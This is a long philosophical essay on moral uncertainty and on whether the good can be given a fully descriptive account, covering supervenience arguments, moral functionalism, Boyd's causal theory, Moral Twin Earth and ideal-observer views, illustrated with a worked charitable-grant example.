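# Moral uncertainty and a fully descriptive account of the good

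## What a fully descriptive account of the good would be

A fully descriptive account of the good would state what makes one outcome better than another without using evaluative words such as "good", "fair", "right" or "deserves". Whether such an account is possible is a question for metaethics, the branch of philosophy that asks what moral claims mean, what (if anything) makes them true and how anyone could know them. The question also matters in practice, because people have to choose between outcomes without having such an account.

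Suppose a charitable fund can make only one grant. Grant A funds a clinic and gives people now alive a total of 100 years of healthy life. Grant B funds a flood barrier and gives people not yet born 150 such years. Grant C funds a farming reform that relieves the suffering of 10,000 hens. The fund's trustees could know all of this for certain, including whether the barrier will hold and what the hens feel now and would feel after the reform, and still not know which grant is best.

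Their trouble is moral uncertainty, which means not knowing what is good or right even when one knows all the relevant non-moral facts. Factual uncertainty, the more familiar kind, is not knowing those facts. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020) think moral uncertainty is the normal condition in ethics. In *Moral Uncertainty*, they describe a government in much the same position as the fund. Its members know exactly what a carbon tax would do (present people would be poorer, future people on balance better off) but not how to weigh one group against the other. Catholic theologians were arguing about how to act under moral uncertainty in the sixteenth century, but in modern times, by the book's count, only one earlier book and fewer than twenty articles had dealt with the topic at length.

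### The grant case as a formula

The trustees' problem is easier to see with symbols. Write the value of an outcome as

value = present years + *f* × future years + *h* × hens relieved

A year of healthy life for someone now alive is the unit. The number *f* is how much a year counts when it goes to someone not yet born, and *h* is how many present years it is worth to relieve one hen. Grant A then scores 100, B scores 150*f* and C scores 10,000*h*. B beats A if *f* is more than two-thirds. C beats A if *h* is more than 0.01, which means that relieving one hen counts for more than about three and a half days of healthy human life. C beats B if *h* is more than 0.015 × *f*. Three trustees who agree on every fact can therefore back three different grants:

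| | *f* | *h* | A | B | C | Best grant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First trustee | 0.5 | 0.001 | 100 | 75 | 10 | A |
| Second trustee | 1 | 0.001 | 100 | 150 | 10 | B |
| Third trustee | 1 | 0.02 | 100 | 150 | 200 | C |

An account that fixed *f* and *h* in descriptive terms would answer the question. It could fix *f* by stating that *f* = 1, for example. Stating that "*f* is whatever weight is fair to future people" would not be enough, because the trustees would still have to work out what is fair, which is roughly what they were stuck on already.

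The additive form is a fairly severe simplification. It gives a year the same weight whoever lives it, so it makes no difference whether the clinic's 100 years go to fifty patients or to three, or how badly off those patients were. It applies one *f* to everyone unborn, whether they are born next spring or in five centuries. It also assumes that value comes in amounts. As MacAskill and colleagues point out, some moral theories only rank options, with no fact about how much better one is than another, and others leave some pairs unranked. Someone who thinks that no exchange rate exists between hens and human years denies that there is an *h*, which is different from being unsure of its value.

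A complete account of the good is therefore defined as a statement in descriptive terms that fixes, for every pair of outcomes, which is better, or that they are equal or incomparable. It need not assign numbers, though the formula does. (In the literature, "complete" also has a narrower technical sense, which applies only to rankings with no incomparable pairs.) A partial account is a descriptive statement that fixes some of these comparisons and leaves others open. If the trustees learned that *f* is 1 and learned nothing about *h*, they would have a partial account, because they would know that B is better than A but not where C ranks.

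All of this concerns the good, meaning which outcomes are better, rather than the right, meaning what to do. Suppose the fund had promised its money to the clinic. A trustee could then agree that B has the best outcome and still think that the fund ought to pay for A. People can be unsure about the good or the right. Effective Altruism Concepts' *Moral uncertainty* contrasts not knowing whether it is wrong to steal, which is a question about the right, with not knowing how to value the well-being of animals, which is a question about the good. LSE's *What ought to be our response to moral uncertainty* (2023) opens with a case of doubt about the right, in which a person holds two moral views. One view permits both of her options, and the other permits only the option she likes less.

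Some philosophers link the right to the good. In *Principia Ethica* (1903), G. E. Moore defined a right action as one that produces the most good, though he later doubted this definition. Without such a link, even a complete account of the good would not settle questions about promising and stealing. The grant case avoids these questions because, by stipulation, the fund has promised nothing to anyone.

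### What counts as descriptive

The definition of "descriptive" must not decide in advance whether goodness is a descriptive matter. Many philosophers use "natural" for this purpose, but Jackson and Pettit (1995) show in *Comments On Van Roojen* why it works badly. If a natural property is a property of things in the natural world, then Moore, naturalism's most famous opponent, was a naturalist, since he thought that happenings in the natural world can be good. If a natural property is a physical one, the definition leaves out any nonphysical minds, though agony in such a mind would presumably matter as much as agony anywhere else.

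Their own proposal is to list the ethical and evaluative terms, remove them from the language, and call the remaining terms descriptive. Descriptive facts are the facts stated in those remaining terms.

Evaluative words are harder to remove cleanly than it sounds, because words such as "cruel" and "brave" seem to describe and evaluate at once. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Naturalism* (2006) reports Jackson's later suggestion to put every doubtful word on the evaluative list. This keeps evaluative words out of the description, but it also removes useful ones. "Healthy", in the statement of grants A and B, is arguably doubtful, so a strict version would have to describe particular symptoms and abilities instead. Some philosophers have doubts even about "pleasurable", a word that anyone who thinks pleasure is the only good would want to keep.

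An account of the good must also be made of descriptions that ascribe properties, which rules out phrases like "the property Moore most discusses in his first book." That phrase contains no evaluative word and does pick out goodness, but Jackson and Pettit say that such a phrase *denotes* the property without *ascribing* it. Calling something pleasant, by contrast, ascribes pleasantness to it. A trustee who learned that the best grant is the one with the most of the property Moore discusses would know nothing new about *f* or *h*.

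Nearly every party to the debate has to deal with supervenience, the thesis that two situations alike in every descriptive respect are alike in every moral respect. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supervenience in Ethics* gives the example of a bank manager who wrongfully embezzles a client's money. It seems that a second act could not be right if it were exactly like the first in the sum, the method, the client's trust, what the manager did with the money and everything that followed. Likewise, if B is the best grant for this fund, it is the best grant for any fund in exactly the same situation.

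This thesis describes what varies with what but doesn't explain the pattern. It also doesn't favour any particular values of *f* and *h*, since a world in which future people count for nothing satisfies it as well as one in which they count in full. Some philosophers reject its stronger forms. Jackson and Pettit use the thesis as the main premise of an argument that goodness is a descriptive property.

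### Five claims that are easy to run together

Someone who says that goodness "comes down to" something describable might mean any of these:

1. Goodness is a descriptive property (the property claim).
2. The word "good" means something descriptive (the meaning claim).
3. People could state a description that matches which outcomes are better (the statement claim).
4. People could know that this description is the correct one (the knowledge claim).
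5. People could use it to choose (the use claim).

The property claim does not entail the meaning claim. Water is H₂O, but nobody could have discovered that by reflecting on the word "water", and people who had never heard of hydrogen used the word perfectly well. Synthetic naturalists think goodness is like water in this respect. Analytic naturalists think the descriptive equivalent is already part of the meaning of "good".

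Nor does the property claim guarantee the statement claim, since the description might be too long for anyone to write out. There is also a view, which Jonathan Dancy has labelled "one-term naturalism", on which goodness is a natural property open to empirical study and "goodness" is the only term that refers to it. Asked which natural property goodness is, a one-term naturalist can answer "goodness", and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy defends this as a coherent reply. It is no help to the trustees, who would have no descriptive sentence from which to read off *f* and *h*. (Naturalism in the narrower sense that matters here is the view that descriptive words can pick goodness out, and one-term naturalism falls outside it.)

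Moore (1903), in *The Subject-Matter of Ethics*, the opening chapter of *Principia Ethica*, denied both the property claim and the meaning claim. He thought that good is a simple quality, like yellow, with no parts for a definition to list. But he distinguished *good*, the quality, from *the good*, meaning all the things that have the quality, and wrote, "I believe the good to be definable". All yellow things produce a certain kind of light vibration, and it is worth finding out which kind, even though nobody means the vibration by "yellow". Similarly, Moore thought ethics should aim to discover which other properties all good things share. He objected only to philosophers who found such a property and claimed that it was goodness itself.

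So an opponent of naturalism can want, and even expect to find, a complete account of the good as defined above. Such an account has to get every comparison right, but it does not have to explain what goodness is.

Someone could state a true descriptive account without knowing that it is true. "*f* = 1 and *h* = 0.004" is a descriptive statement that is easy to write down and, for all anyone knows, exactly right. People could also fail to recognise a true account of what "good" means. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Non-Naturalism* gives the example of grammar. Competent speakers mostly follow the rules of their language, yet might not accept a correct statement of one of those rules if a linguist showed it to them.

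An account could be true and known to be true but still be unusable because it requires information that no trustee will ever have, such as everything that will happen behind the flood barrier for the next thousand years. People can also use an account that nobody knows to be correct, as the trustees would if they simply voted on *f* and *h*.

### Five positions

Naturalists hold that goodness is a property that descriptive words can pick out, so they accept the property claim. They disagree with one another about the meaning claim. Most of them think people learn what is good in broadly the way they learn about the rest of the world, which is a version of the knowledge claim.

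A second group holds that the good is whatever people would want under better conditions than their actual ones, such as having full information and making no errors of reasoning. Its members accept the property claim, provided they can describe those conditions without evaluative words, and they can already outline their account. The knowledge and use claims are harder for them because nobody has ever been in those conditions.

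Non-naturalists hold that there are moral facts and that they differ in kind from descriptive facts. They reject the property and meaning claims but can accept the other three. Moore accepted the statement claim. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moore's Moral Philosophy*, he thought that people know the basic truths about what is good by direct insight, without inferring them from anything non-moral.

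Expressivists hold that moral judgements express attitudes or plans rather than describe anything. Van Roojen (2015), in *Expressivism*, speaks of "pro and con attitudes as opposed to cognitive attitudes such as belief". Expressivists reject the property and meaning claims. They can accept the use claim, since a trustee can state the *f* and *h* that she favours and choose by them. Whether she can also *know* that they are correct depends on how much of ordinary moral talk expressivism can accommodate, and most contemporary expressivists are trying to accommodate a good deal of it.

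Error theorists think that moral judgements try to state facts, but that no such facts exist. Joyce stresses in *Error Theory* that the missing facts include non-objective ones, so appealing to facts about people's opinions would not make the judgements true. Error theorists reject the property claim. On their view no outcome is better than any other, so a description of the good has nothing to match, and the statement and knowledge claims fail too. In J. L. Mackie's version, the best known, moral words purport to refer to something non-natural, which also rules out the meaning claim. The trustees could still adopt a pair of numbers and choose by them, but they could not justify doing so by claiming that the numbers were correct.

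Metaethical uncertainty is not knowing which view of the nature of moral claims is true. A trustee can have it without moral uncertainty if she is quite sure that *f* is 1 but has no idea what sort of fact, if any, makes it so. Conversely, a trustee may be convinced of naturalism but have no idea what *h* is. Gloor (2022), in *Moral Uncertainty and Moral Realism Are in Tension*, thinks that the phrase "moral uncertainty" is often used for metaethical uncertainty, and also for two other conditions. A person may be unsure what she would value after ideal reflection, or her values may be under-defined. In the second case, there may not yet be an answer for the trustee asking about hens to find.

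## The view that goodness is a descriptive property

The most discussed argument for naturalism tries to show that supervenience, which nearly every opponent of naturalism accepts, rules out a moral property separate from the descriptive ones. The argument doesn't depend on any theory about which descriptive property goodness is. Jackson and Pettit set out a short version in 1995, and Jackson gave a longer one in *From Metaphysics to Ethics* (1998).

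### From a moral sentence to a descriptive one

The premise, which they call (S), is about possible worlds, meaning complete ways that things might be:

(S) If two possible worlds are exactly alike descriptively, they are exactly alike ethically.

The description of a world here includes what people and animals feel, want and approve of, and how they would respond in circumstances that never arise. So someone who thinks that value depends partly on attitudes can also accept (S).

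Now take any sentence E about how things stand ethically. E may contain descriptive words as well, but its truth value must not change from one world to another unless the worlds differ ethically. ("The barrier is the best grant and it is raining" fails this test, because a change in the weather could make it false.) The argument then runs as follows:

1. Gather all the possible worlds in which E is true.
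2. Describe each of them completely, without evaluative words. Call the descriptions D₁, D₂, D₃ and so on.
3. Join the descriptions with "or". The result, D, is also descriptive, since "or" is not an evaluative word.
4. E entails D. If E is true in some world, that world is one of those gathered in step 1, so one of the descriptions fits it, and D is true there.
5. D entails E. Suppose that D were true and E false in some world. One of the descriptions, say D₂, would fit that world, which would make it descriptively identical to a world in which E is true. The two worlds would then differ ethically without differing descriptively, and (S) rules that out.

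So every claim about how things are ethically is equivalent to some descriptive claim.

A small example shows what D looks like. Suppose only two descriptive facts could vary, whether the flood barrier holds and whether hens can suffer, so there are four possible worlds. Grant B achieves nothing if the barrier fails, and grant C achieves nothing if hens cannot suffer. Let E be "The clinic is not the best grant", and suppose the third trustee's weights are correct (*f* = 1 and *h* = 0.02).

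| World | Barrier holds? | Hens can suffer? | A | B | C | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Yes | 100 | 150 | 200 | True |
| 2 | Yes | No | 100 | 150 | 0 | True |
| 3 | No | Yes | 100 | 0 | 200 | True |
| 4 | No | No | 100 | 0 | 0 | False |

Joining the descriptions of worlds 1, 2 and 3 gives a D that shortens to "The barrier holds or hens can suffer (or both)". This D contains no evaluative word and is true in exactly the worlds where E is true.

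But if the second trustee is right, and *h* is only 0.001, then C never scores more than 10. In that case E is true only in worlds 1 and 2, and D shortens to "The barrier holds". The argument shows that there is a D without showing what it is, and anyone who wanted to write it down would have to know the weights already. (The real D would also be enormously long, and perhaps infinite.)

Jackson thinks that ethics depends more tightly on the underlying facts than psychology does. Majors (2005) explains in *Moral Discourse and Descriptive Properties* that two worlds could be physically identical even if one of them also contained a ghost, so the claim that minds supervene on physical facts needs some restriction. (S) seems to need none, because a full description of a world would include any ghosts in it. If so, any two worlds that can be distinguished in moral language can also be distinguished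 in descriptive language.

Williamson (2001), in *Ethics, supervenience and Ramsey sentences*, objects that (S) is too weak for Jackson's purposes. Jackson wanted a descriptive predicate to match each moral predicate, such as "is right", but (S) only compares whole worlds. It allows a perfectly symmetrical world in which two people do exactly the same thing in exactly the same circumstances, yet one act is right and the other wrong. Every descriptive duplicate of this world could have the same pattern, so (S) would hold, but no descriptive predicate would apply to only one of the acts. Ruling this out requires the stronger thesis that any two *acts* alike in every descriptive respect are morally alike. Williamson thinks that such stronger theses are more doubtful than (S). Still, the cases that make supervenience plausible are typically about two acts, as in the example of the embezzling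 bank manager. A ranking of outcomes may also not need the stronger thesis, if an outcome is a whole way that the world could go.

Putting every doubtful word on the evaluative list causes a different problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy considers a hedonist who thinks that goodness is pleasantness, and that two worlds could differ only in how much pleasantness they contain. If "pleasant" is on the evaluative list, then on this hedonist's view the two worlds are descriptively alike but ethically different, and Jackson's premise (S) is false. The obvious remedy is to count "pleasant" as descriptive, but then Jackson needs a better principle for sorting words than treating every doubtful one as evaluative.

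### From equivalence to identity

If the argument so far works, it is enough for a complete account of the good, and Moore could have accepted it. Naturalists need the further claim that the moral predicate and the matching descriptive predicate ascribe the same property.

Jackson and Pettit say that they have not proved this, but they think the equivalence makes a very strong case for it. Stratton-Lake (2018), in *Necessarily co-extensive predicates and reduction*, quotes Jackson's later verdict that this reason is "strong but not apodictic", meaning that it falls short of certainty.

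The standard test case is the triangle, because every triangle with equal sides has equal angles, and the reverse, in every possible world. Jackson and Pettit hold that being equilateral and being equiangular are one property, because by a property they mean a way that things might be, and no triangle could be one without being the other. They attribute the apparent difference to people's concepts. Majors thinks this comes close to assuming the conclusion. He argues that sides are not angles, so a relation among a triangle's sides is not a relation among its angles. He also points out that Jackson's principle would leave only one property that everything has necessarily, so being identical to oneself would be the same property as being such that seven is prime.

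Suikkanen's *Non-Naturalism* describes how Elliott Sober tried to settle a similar case with an example involving two machines. One machine detects closed figures with straight sides, and the other detects anything with three angles. A triangle sets off both. Sober claims that the triangle's being a closed straight-sided figure with three *sides* sets off only the first machine, and its being one with three *angles* sets off only the second. If the properties have different effects, they are different properties. Suikkanen likes the example but admits that it remains controversial, and it didn't persuade Jackson.

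Campbell Brown (2011) hoped to do without such intuitions. *The Failure of Brown's New Supervenience Argument* (Wielenberg 2011) sets out a version of his argument in which a property is redundant if we could remove it and still distinguish all the same possible worlds. Given supervenience, any non-descriptive moral property is redundant, since two worlds that differ in goodness also differ descriptively. Brown adds that there are no redundant properties, on the principle that we should posit only as many properties as we need to distinguish possibilities. It follows that all moral properties are descriptive.

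Wielenberg accepts everything except Brown's claim that there are no redundant properties, which he thinks would refute other views far too easily. Suppose that an infallible, all-knowing God exists in every possible world. Then a proposition is true exactly when God believes it, so *being believed by God* is redundant, and by the same reasoning so is *being true*. If there were no redundant properties, at least one of these two would not exist, and anyone who thinks that there are truths could conclude in a few lines that there is no such God. Similarly, Colin McGinn's theory of consciousness makes the felt quality of experience distinct from brain states but entailed by them, so Brown's principle would refute it regardless of McGinn's reasons. Brown could fall back on the weaker claim that no *simple* property is redundant, since complex properties such as being red and square require no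 further commitment once one accepts redness and squareness. This claim still applies to goodness as Moore conceived it, which is simple, but Wielenberg answers that it also applies to McGinn's felt qualities, which are simple too.

Wielenberg seems right about this. Economy is a reason not to posit a property that nothing supports. But non-naturalists do offer support, for example that people directly see that some events are good, or that nobody can deliberate without assuming that some options are better. Their reasons may be bad, but Brown's test does not show this.

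Another objection grants that there is only one property but denies that it is descriptive. Majors proposes that a property belongs to a kind only if the vocabulary of that kind can pick it out, as the vocabulary of physics can pick out electrons. Assembling D requires knowing in which worlds E is true, which takes moral knowledge, so he concludes that descriptive vocabulary alone does not pick out goodness. He thinks adding D to the vocabulary as a new term would be cheating, since the same move would make any property count as natural.

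This version of the objection seems to rest on confusing finding a description with understanding it. In the four-world example, selecting the sentence "The barrier holds or hens can suffer" takes moral knowledge, but someone with no moral views could understand the sentence and check whether it is true. The need for moral knowledge is a problem for the claim that people could *know* which description is correct, but less clearly for the claim that goodness is a descriptive property.

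Majors's second version is harder to answer. Electrons form a physical kind because they share a certain mass and charge, but the worlds on D's list may have nothing descriptive in common except being on it. Stratton-Lake develops the point with water. Chemists examined samples of water, found that they shared a composition, and concluded that "water" and "H₂O" necessarily apply to the same things. Jackson reverses this order. He starts by constructing a predicate that necessarily applies to the same things as "right", and infers from this what rightness is like. Stratton-Lake compares this to learning that "Hesperus" and "Phosphorus" name the same planet, from which an astronomer can't work out what the planet is made of.

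Whether good outcomes have something descriptive in common is a question for ethics proper. If hedonists are right, better outcomes contain a greater balance of pleasure over pain, and D is a very clumsy way of saying so. If many different things are good and no formula unites them, D may be only a list. Suikkanen similarly says that claiming rightness is unified and D is not would require defending pluralism, or particularism (the view that no general principles capture what is right). So the step to identifying goodness with D looks most plausible to someone who already has a fairly simple theory of the good, and supervenience does not supply one.

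Suikkanen's own verdict on the argument rests on Leibniz's law, the principle that identical things share all their properties. Non-naturalists have always said that moral properties have features that descriptive ones lack: moral reflection can reveal that an act is right without a complete empirical survey, an act is right *because* of some of its other features, such as making people happy, and rightness by its nature bears on what to do. If any of this is true, rightness is not the property that D's counterpart ascribes, even if the two necessarily coincide. Anyone who insists that necessarily coinciding properties are always identical is therefore assuming that the non-naturalists are wrong. Jackson could give independent reasons for thinking they are wrong, but if those reasons were good, he wouldn't need the supervenience argument.

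One way out of this dilemma is to defend an austere form of nominalism, the view that only particular objects exist and that talk about properties is really talk about sets of them. One version treats a property as a function that assigns to each possible world a set of things in it. Predicates that apply to the same things in every world then correspond to the same function, and so to the same property. The problem is that a function that assigns a random set of objects to each world would also count as a property, unless the nominalist can say what is special about the functions that do count.

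Jackson has independent reasons for his view. He calls non-descriptive moral properties "ethical idlers", because someone who learns that an act would kill many people and save nobody can reject it without checking whether it has some further property. Majors replies that this shows only supervenience, meaning that the descriptive facts settle the moral ones. Suikkanen adds that the complaint applies equally to Jackson's own view, since nobody rejects the act because it has a certain infinitely disjunctive property either. Jackson also asks why a moral property would accompany some descriptive properties and not others. Suikkanen thinks non-naturalists can answer this by doing ethics, since it matters morally that an act saves someone but not that it lasts 28 seconds.

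Naturalists may do better to treat supervenience as something that needs explaining. If goodness is a descriptive property, then of course there is no difference in goodness without a descriptive difference. Otherwise, it is odd that goodness never varies independently of the descriptive properties. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses an argument by Tristram McPherson that a necessary connection nobody can explain counts against a theory. This argument is more modest than Jackson's, because it favours naturalism only to the extent that rival views explain the connection less well. But it doesn't need the principle about triangles, and it is probably the strongest argument naturalists can draw from supervenience.

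Successfully identifying goodness with a descriptive property would still leave open why it is that property rather than another. This question is the trustees' whole problem, because three different settings of *f* and *h* correspond to three different descriptive properties.

### Moral functionalism

Jackson's method for finding which descriptive property goodness is is called moral functionalism. He treats "good", "right" and "fair" roughly as David Lewis treated the theoretical terms of a science, whose meaning comes from their place in the theory. Jackson and Pettit distinguish moral functionalism from the supervenience argument and object to van Roojen's suggestion that one leads to the other.

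The starting point is what Jackson calls mature folk morality, meaning what people would believe about morality if they had fully reflected on their present beliefs and argued them through. The next step is to write all of this down as one long sentence, replace each moral word with a variable, and say that there are properties related in the way that the sentence describes. Philosophers call the result a Ramsey sentence. Here is a toy version with three platitudes:

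1. If two outcomes differ only in that one contains more years of healthy life, that one is better.
2. If two outcomes differ only in that fewer hens suffer in one, that one is better.
3. If two acts differ only in their outcomes, one ought to prefer the act with the better outcome.

The moral words are "better" and "ought to prefer". Replacing them with *R* and *Q* gives the sentence "There are relations *R* and *Q* such that (1) an outcome with more healthy years bears *R* to an otherwise identical alternative; (2) so does an outcome with fewer suffering hens; and (3) when two acts differ only in their outcomes, and one outcome bears *R* to the other, the act with the first outcome bears *Q* to the act with the second." This sentence contains no moral words, if "healthy" and "suffering" are treated as descriptive. "Better than" then refers to whichever relation fits the role of *R*.

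However, a great many relations fit the toy theory. Let *R* be the relation of scoring higher on the trustees' formula with the first trustee's weights, *f* = 0.5 and *h* = 0.001. Extra years and relieving a hen always raise the score, so *R* satisfies the first two clauses, and one can define *Q* to satisfy the third. The second and third trustees' weights also work, as does any other pair of positive numbers. The theory implies that *f* and *h* are above zero, which the trustees already knew, and it is compatible with all three grants.

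Williamson raises this difficulty for the full theory. Jackson's definitions assume that exactly one set of properties satisfies folk morality. But Williamson warns that if folk morality is weak enough to guarantee that something satisfies it, it may also be weak enough for several sets of properties to do so. Strengthening it risks leaving nothing that satisfies it. Adding "A year of life counts the same whenever someone lives it" to the toy theory would fix *f* at 1, but the first trustee doesn't believe it. If we also added "Years count for more when they go to people now alive", nothing would satisfy the theory.

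A defender can reply that three platitudes are a caricature of the mature theory, which would contain thousands of judgements about cases, including cases like the grants. Those judgements might leave only one candidate, but that depends on whether people who reflected fully would end up agreeing, and a theory that relies on their agreement does not show that they would agree. Horgan and Timmons (1996), in *From Moral Realism to Moral Relativism in One Easy Step*, doubt that common sense can single out one property. Some platitudes only connect moral words with each other, such as "If an action is wrong, one ought not to do it", and these barely restrict which properties could fill the roles. They think the uncontroversial platitudes about what is good or wrong are also too thin to single anything out. Michael Smith, who accepts much of Jackson's approach, also doubts that the network alone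 could fix what moral words refer to.

### Boyd's causal account

Richard Boyd (1988) looks for the property that "good" refers to in the causes of people's moral talk, rather than in shared platitudes. He models this on how scientific terms refer. People who knew no chemistry were still talking about H₂O when they said "water", because the H₂O in their wells prompted their use of the word.

On Boyd's account of reference, as Horgan and Timmons quote it, a term refers to a property, roughly, if causal mechanisms tend to make what people say with the term approximately true of that property over time. These mechanisms can include reasonably reliable ways of recognising easy cases, the passing on of roughly correct beliefs, and deference to experts. When these mechanisms exist, the property "causally regulates" the use of the term.

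Health is a helpful comparison. Sound digestion, steady breathing, strength and freedom from pain tend to occur together and support one another. The word "healthy" responded to this cluster long before anyone understood the physiology, and doctors have since corrected many beliefs about what is healthy without changing the subject. On Boyd's view goodness could be a cluster of this sort. David Brink, whose theory Horgan and Timmons combine with Boyd's, suggests that moral properties have to do with the survival and flourishing of human beings, including their needs, wants and distinctive capacities. (As it stands, this would make the hens' relief good only so far as it serves people, so it would need extending before it could give the third trustee what she wants.)

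The account has two attractions for a naturalist. It does not require any descriptive phrase to mean the same as "good", so Moore's objection to such definitions does not apply. It also allows people to refer to a property while being seriously mistaken about it. Boyd points out that Newtonian physicists were talking about mass and energy even though they were badly wrong about space and time. Similarly, people who defended slavery or the divine right of kings could have been talking about the same moral properties as their critics, but with judgement distorted by self-interest. The three trustees could all be referring to one property, with one true value of *f* and one of *h*, although at most one of them has the values right.

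### Moral Twin Earth

Horgan and Timmons have argued in many papers that this theory gives the wrong result when two communities differ enough. They adapt Hilary Putnam's Twin Earth thought experiment, in which the liquid in Twin Earth's lakes and taps looks and tastes like water but has a different chemical make-up, XYZ. Most people judge that the Twin Earthers' word "water" refers to XYZ. If a visitor from Earth says "That isn't water" about a glass of XYZ and her host says "Yes, it is", they are both right and don't really disagree.

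On *Moral* Twin Earth, the inhabitants have words that sound like "good" and "right" and are used in the same way. According to Väyrynen's *A Simple Escape from Moral Twin Earth*, they use these words to assess actions and institutions, are normally disposed to do what they call "right", and regard it as especially important in deciding what to do. But we can suppose that the words are regulated on Earth by whether an option maximises happiness, and on Moral Twin Earth by whether one could will the option as a universal law, which is Kant's test. An Earther says that killing one innocent person to save many would be good, and a Twin Earther says that it would not be. The causal theory implies that they are talking about different properties and are no more in conflict than the two people with the glass of XYZ. Horgan and Timmons think this is clearly wrong, because the two are having a moral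 disagreement.

In their 1996 paper they use Martians to make the same point about theories that tie moral words to the results of ideal reflection. In their example, perfect reflection would lead all humans to a theory on which only consequences matter, and all Martians to one based on duties. If the two peoples met, traded and learned each other's languages, they would surely translate each other's moral words and argue about right and wrong. They accuse theories that deny this of "chauvinistic conceptual relativism", because such theories build one group's standards into the meaning of the words. They suggest that the problem may already exist on Earth. Putnam once described a colleague, whom they identify as Robert Nozick, who thought all government welfare spending morally impermissible. Both men were well informed and had thought their positions through. If different standards regulate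 their words, the causal theory implies that their long dispute was a misunderstanding.

The same case works against moral functionalism. Another community's settled platitudes might pick out a slightly different property than ours do, so that one extra kind of act counts as "right" there. Suikkanen, drawing on later work by Horgan and Timmons, observes that visitors from Earth would have no reason to contest their hosts' verdict on such an act, since it has the property the hosts ascribe to it. Freiman (2014), in *Goodness and Moral Twin Earth*, presents the case as a threat to naturalist realism as a whole. Any naturalist theory precise enough to give moral words definite referents would seem to make the moral facts differ between worlds with the same relevant natural facts.

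Both methods were supposed to tell the trustees which property goodness is. If Horgan and Timmons are right, someone could correctly identify what regulates the word "good" in the trustees' community, determine *f* and *h* from that, and still not have shown that another community with different weights is mistaken.

### Replies to Moral Twin Earth

Väyrynen thinks critics have overlooked a clause in Boyd's theory. A word refers to a property only if the causal links tend to bring its users closer to the truth about that property over time. If the views on the two planets later converge, then very probably one property regulated both vocabularies all along, and the theory implies, in line with common sense, that the planets disagreed. If their views stay apart even without bias or bad luck, then at least one planet is failing to approach the truth about moral goodness. In that case the planets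 can't be as alike as they are supposed to be in the story. Either the word "good" plays different roles in their lives, or one side began with much less accurate beliefs, or its methods of moral reasoning are less reliable. Väyrynen argues that once any of these differences is made explicit, it is no longer obvious that the two words refer to the same thing.

This helps Boyd, but it may not be enough. Putnam and Nozick seem to disagree about welfare whether or not further argument would ever lead them to agree, and even if we don't think that one of them reasons less reliably. Väyrynen also notes that Boyd himself was prepared to say that "good" might *partially* denote each of two properties if moral views developed towards incommensurable ways of achieving human flourishing. In that case there might be no single correct *f* for the trustees to discover, which is a problem for anyone who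 wanted a complete account.

David Plunkett and Tim Sundell argue that disagreement does not require a shared referent. Two people can be in real conflict because they are pressing for different uses of a word that governs what everyone does. If so, the Earther and the Twin Earther could disagree about whom to kill or spare even though their words refer to different properties. But their dispute would then be about which standard to live by, and a naturalist who wanted the facts about goodness to settle such disputes will not find that very satisfying.

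Janice Dowell (2014), in *The Metaethical Insignificance of Moral Twin Earth*, rejects the use of intuitions about Moral Twin Earth as evidence for what moral words mean. She argues that competent speakers have some authority about their own language, because their dispositions to use a word help to determine its meaning. Judgements about Putnam's case are therefore some evidence, since they show how English speakers are disposed to apply their word "water". Moral Twin Earth instead requires a judgement about whether a word in an imaginary foreign language means the same as an English one, and competence in English doesn't qualify anyone to make that judgement. Muñoz, in *Moral Language and Moral Discovery*, summarises Dowell's conclusion as the claim that the intuition has no probative value.

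Horgan and Timmons treat such intuitions as linguists treat judgements about grammar, as fallible but often strong evidence. The comparison seems to favour Dowell, since linguists ask native speakers about their own language and would not ask them to judge the grammar of a language that nobody speaks. But people do recognise moral words in unfamiliar languages, largely by looking at the role the words play.

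Sinhababu (2018), in *One-Person Moral Twin Earth Cases*, avoids Dowell's objection by removing the second speaker. In the example, you have been in a spaceship crash, and a forensic report tells your nurse that you came from the planet where total happiness regulates the use of moral words. You think it would be wrong to push a man off a bridge to stop a runaway trolley, even though doing so would save more lives. The nurse supposes that the crash has scrambled your moral judgement. Yet the report doesn't seem to settle that pushing him is right, and we can reach that answer without translating a foreign word. This is a good reply to Dowell, although a determined naturalist could say that people also doubted at first whether chemistry could settle what water is.

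Some naturalists accept the intuition and try to explain it. In *Reference Magnetism as a Solution to the Moral Twin Earth Problem*, Dunaway (2016) argues that moral words keep the same referent across unusually large differences in use, and that the best explanation is reference magnetism. On this view, some properties are more eligible than others for words to refer to, so a word can refer to one of them even when its speakers' usage fits another property slightly better. If goodness is such a property, people on both planets could be talking about it, and at least one group would be wrong. However, a property has to be fairly unified to be eligible in this way. A hedonist can point to pleasure, but if the best available description of the good is an endless list of worlds joined by "or", it is hard to see why that list would be more eligible than the slightly different list on the other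 planet.

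## The view that the good is what we would want under ideal conditions

Moral functionalism and Boyd's causal theory both look for the property that people are already talking about when they say "good". Defenders of idealised preferences instead describe a procedure for improving people's preferences. The general form of their view is

*x* is better than *y* if and only if *S*, under conditions *C*, would prefer *x* to *y*.

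A defender of the view has to say who *S* is and what *C* involves, but she does not have to list good things or weight them, because the weights are whatever *S* would settle on.

This view makes a descriptive account much easier to write down. The trustees could not use "*f* is whatever weight is fair to future people" because "fair" is evaluative. "*f* is the weight that *S* would give to future years under conditions *C*" is descriptive if *C* can be spelled out without evaluative words. It also fits on one line, unlike the endless list of worlds in the supervenience argument. But the trustees could accept it and still have no idea whether *f* is 0.5 or 1. It also fixes *f* only if *S* would end up with a single set of preferences, which David Sobel (1994), Rosati (1995), Loeb (1995) and, more recently, Joe Carlsmith have doubted.

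This view holds that an outcome is better *because* *S* would prefer it. Moore could have agreed to something weaker, that a well-informed and impartial person would never get a comparison wrong, since she could be a perfect guide to a goodness that did not depend on her. In *Subjectivism and Idealization*, Sobel (2009) says that the relevant desires ground the truth about what is good and do not merely track it. Plato raised the same issue in the *Euthyphro*, where Socrates asks whether the gods love what is pious because it is pious, or whether it is pious because they love it.

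### Whose preferences, and in what conditions

Roderick Firth gave the best-known impartial version in "Ethical Absolutism and the Ideal Observer" (1952). On his analysis, to call something right or good is to say that any ideal observer would react to it in a certain way. The observer knows every non-ethical fact and can picture all of them as vividly as if perceiving them. The analysis would be circular if he also needed to know which outcomes were better. He has no interest in or passion about any particular person or thing, is consistent, and is otherwise a normal human being. Such an observer need not exist. The analysis gives moral verdicts that hold for everyone, rather than an account of what is good for someone.

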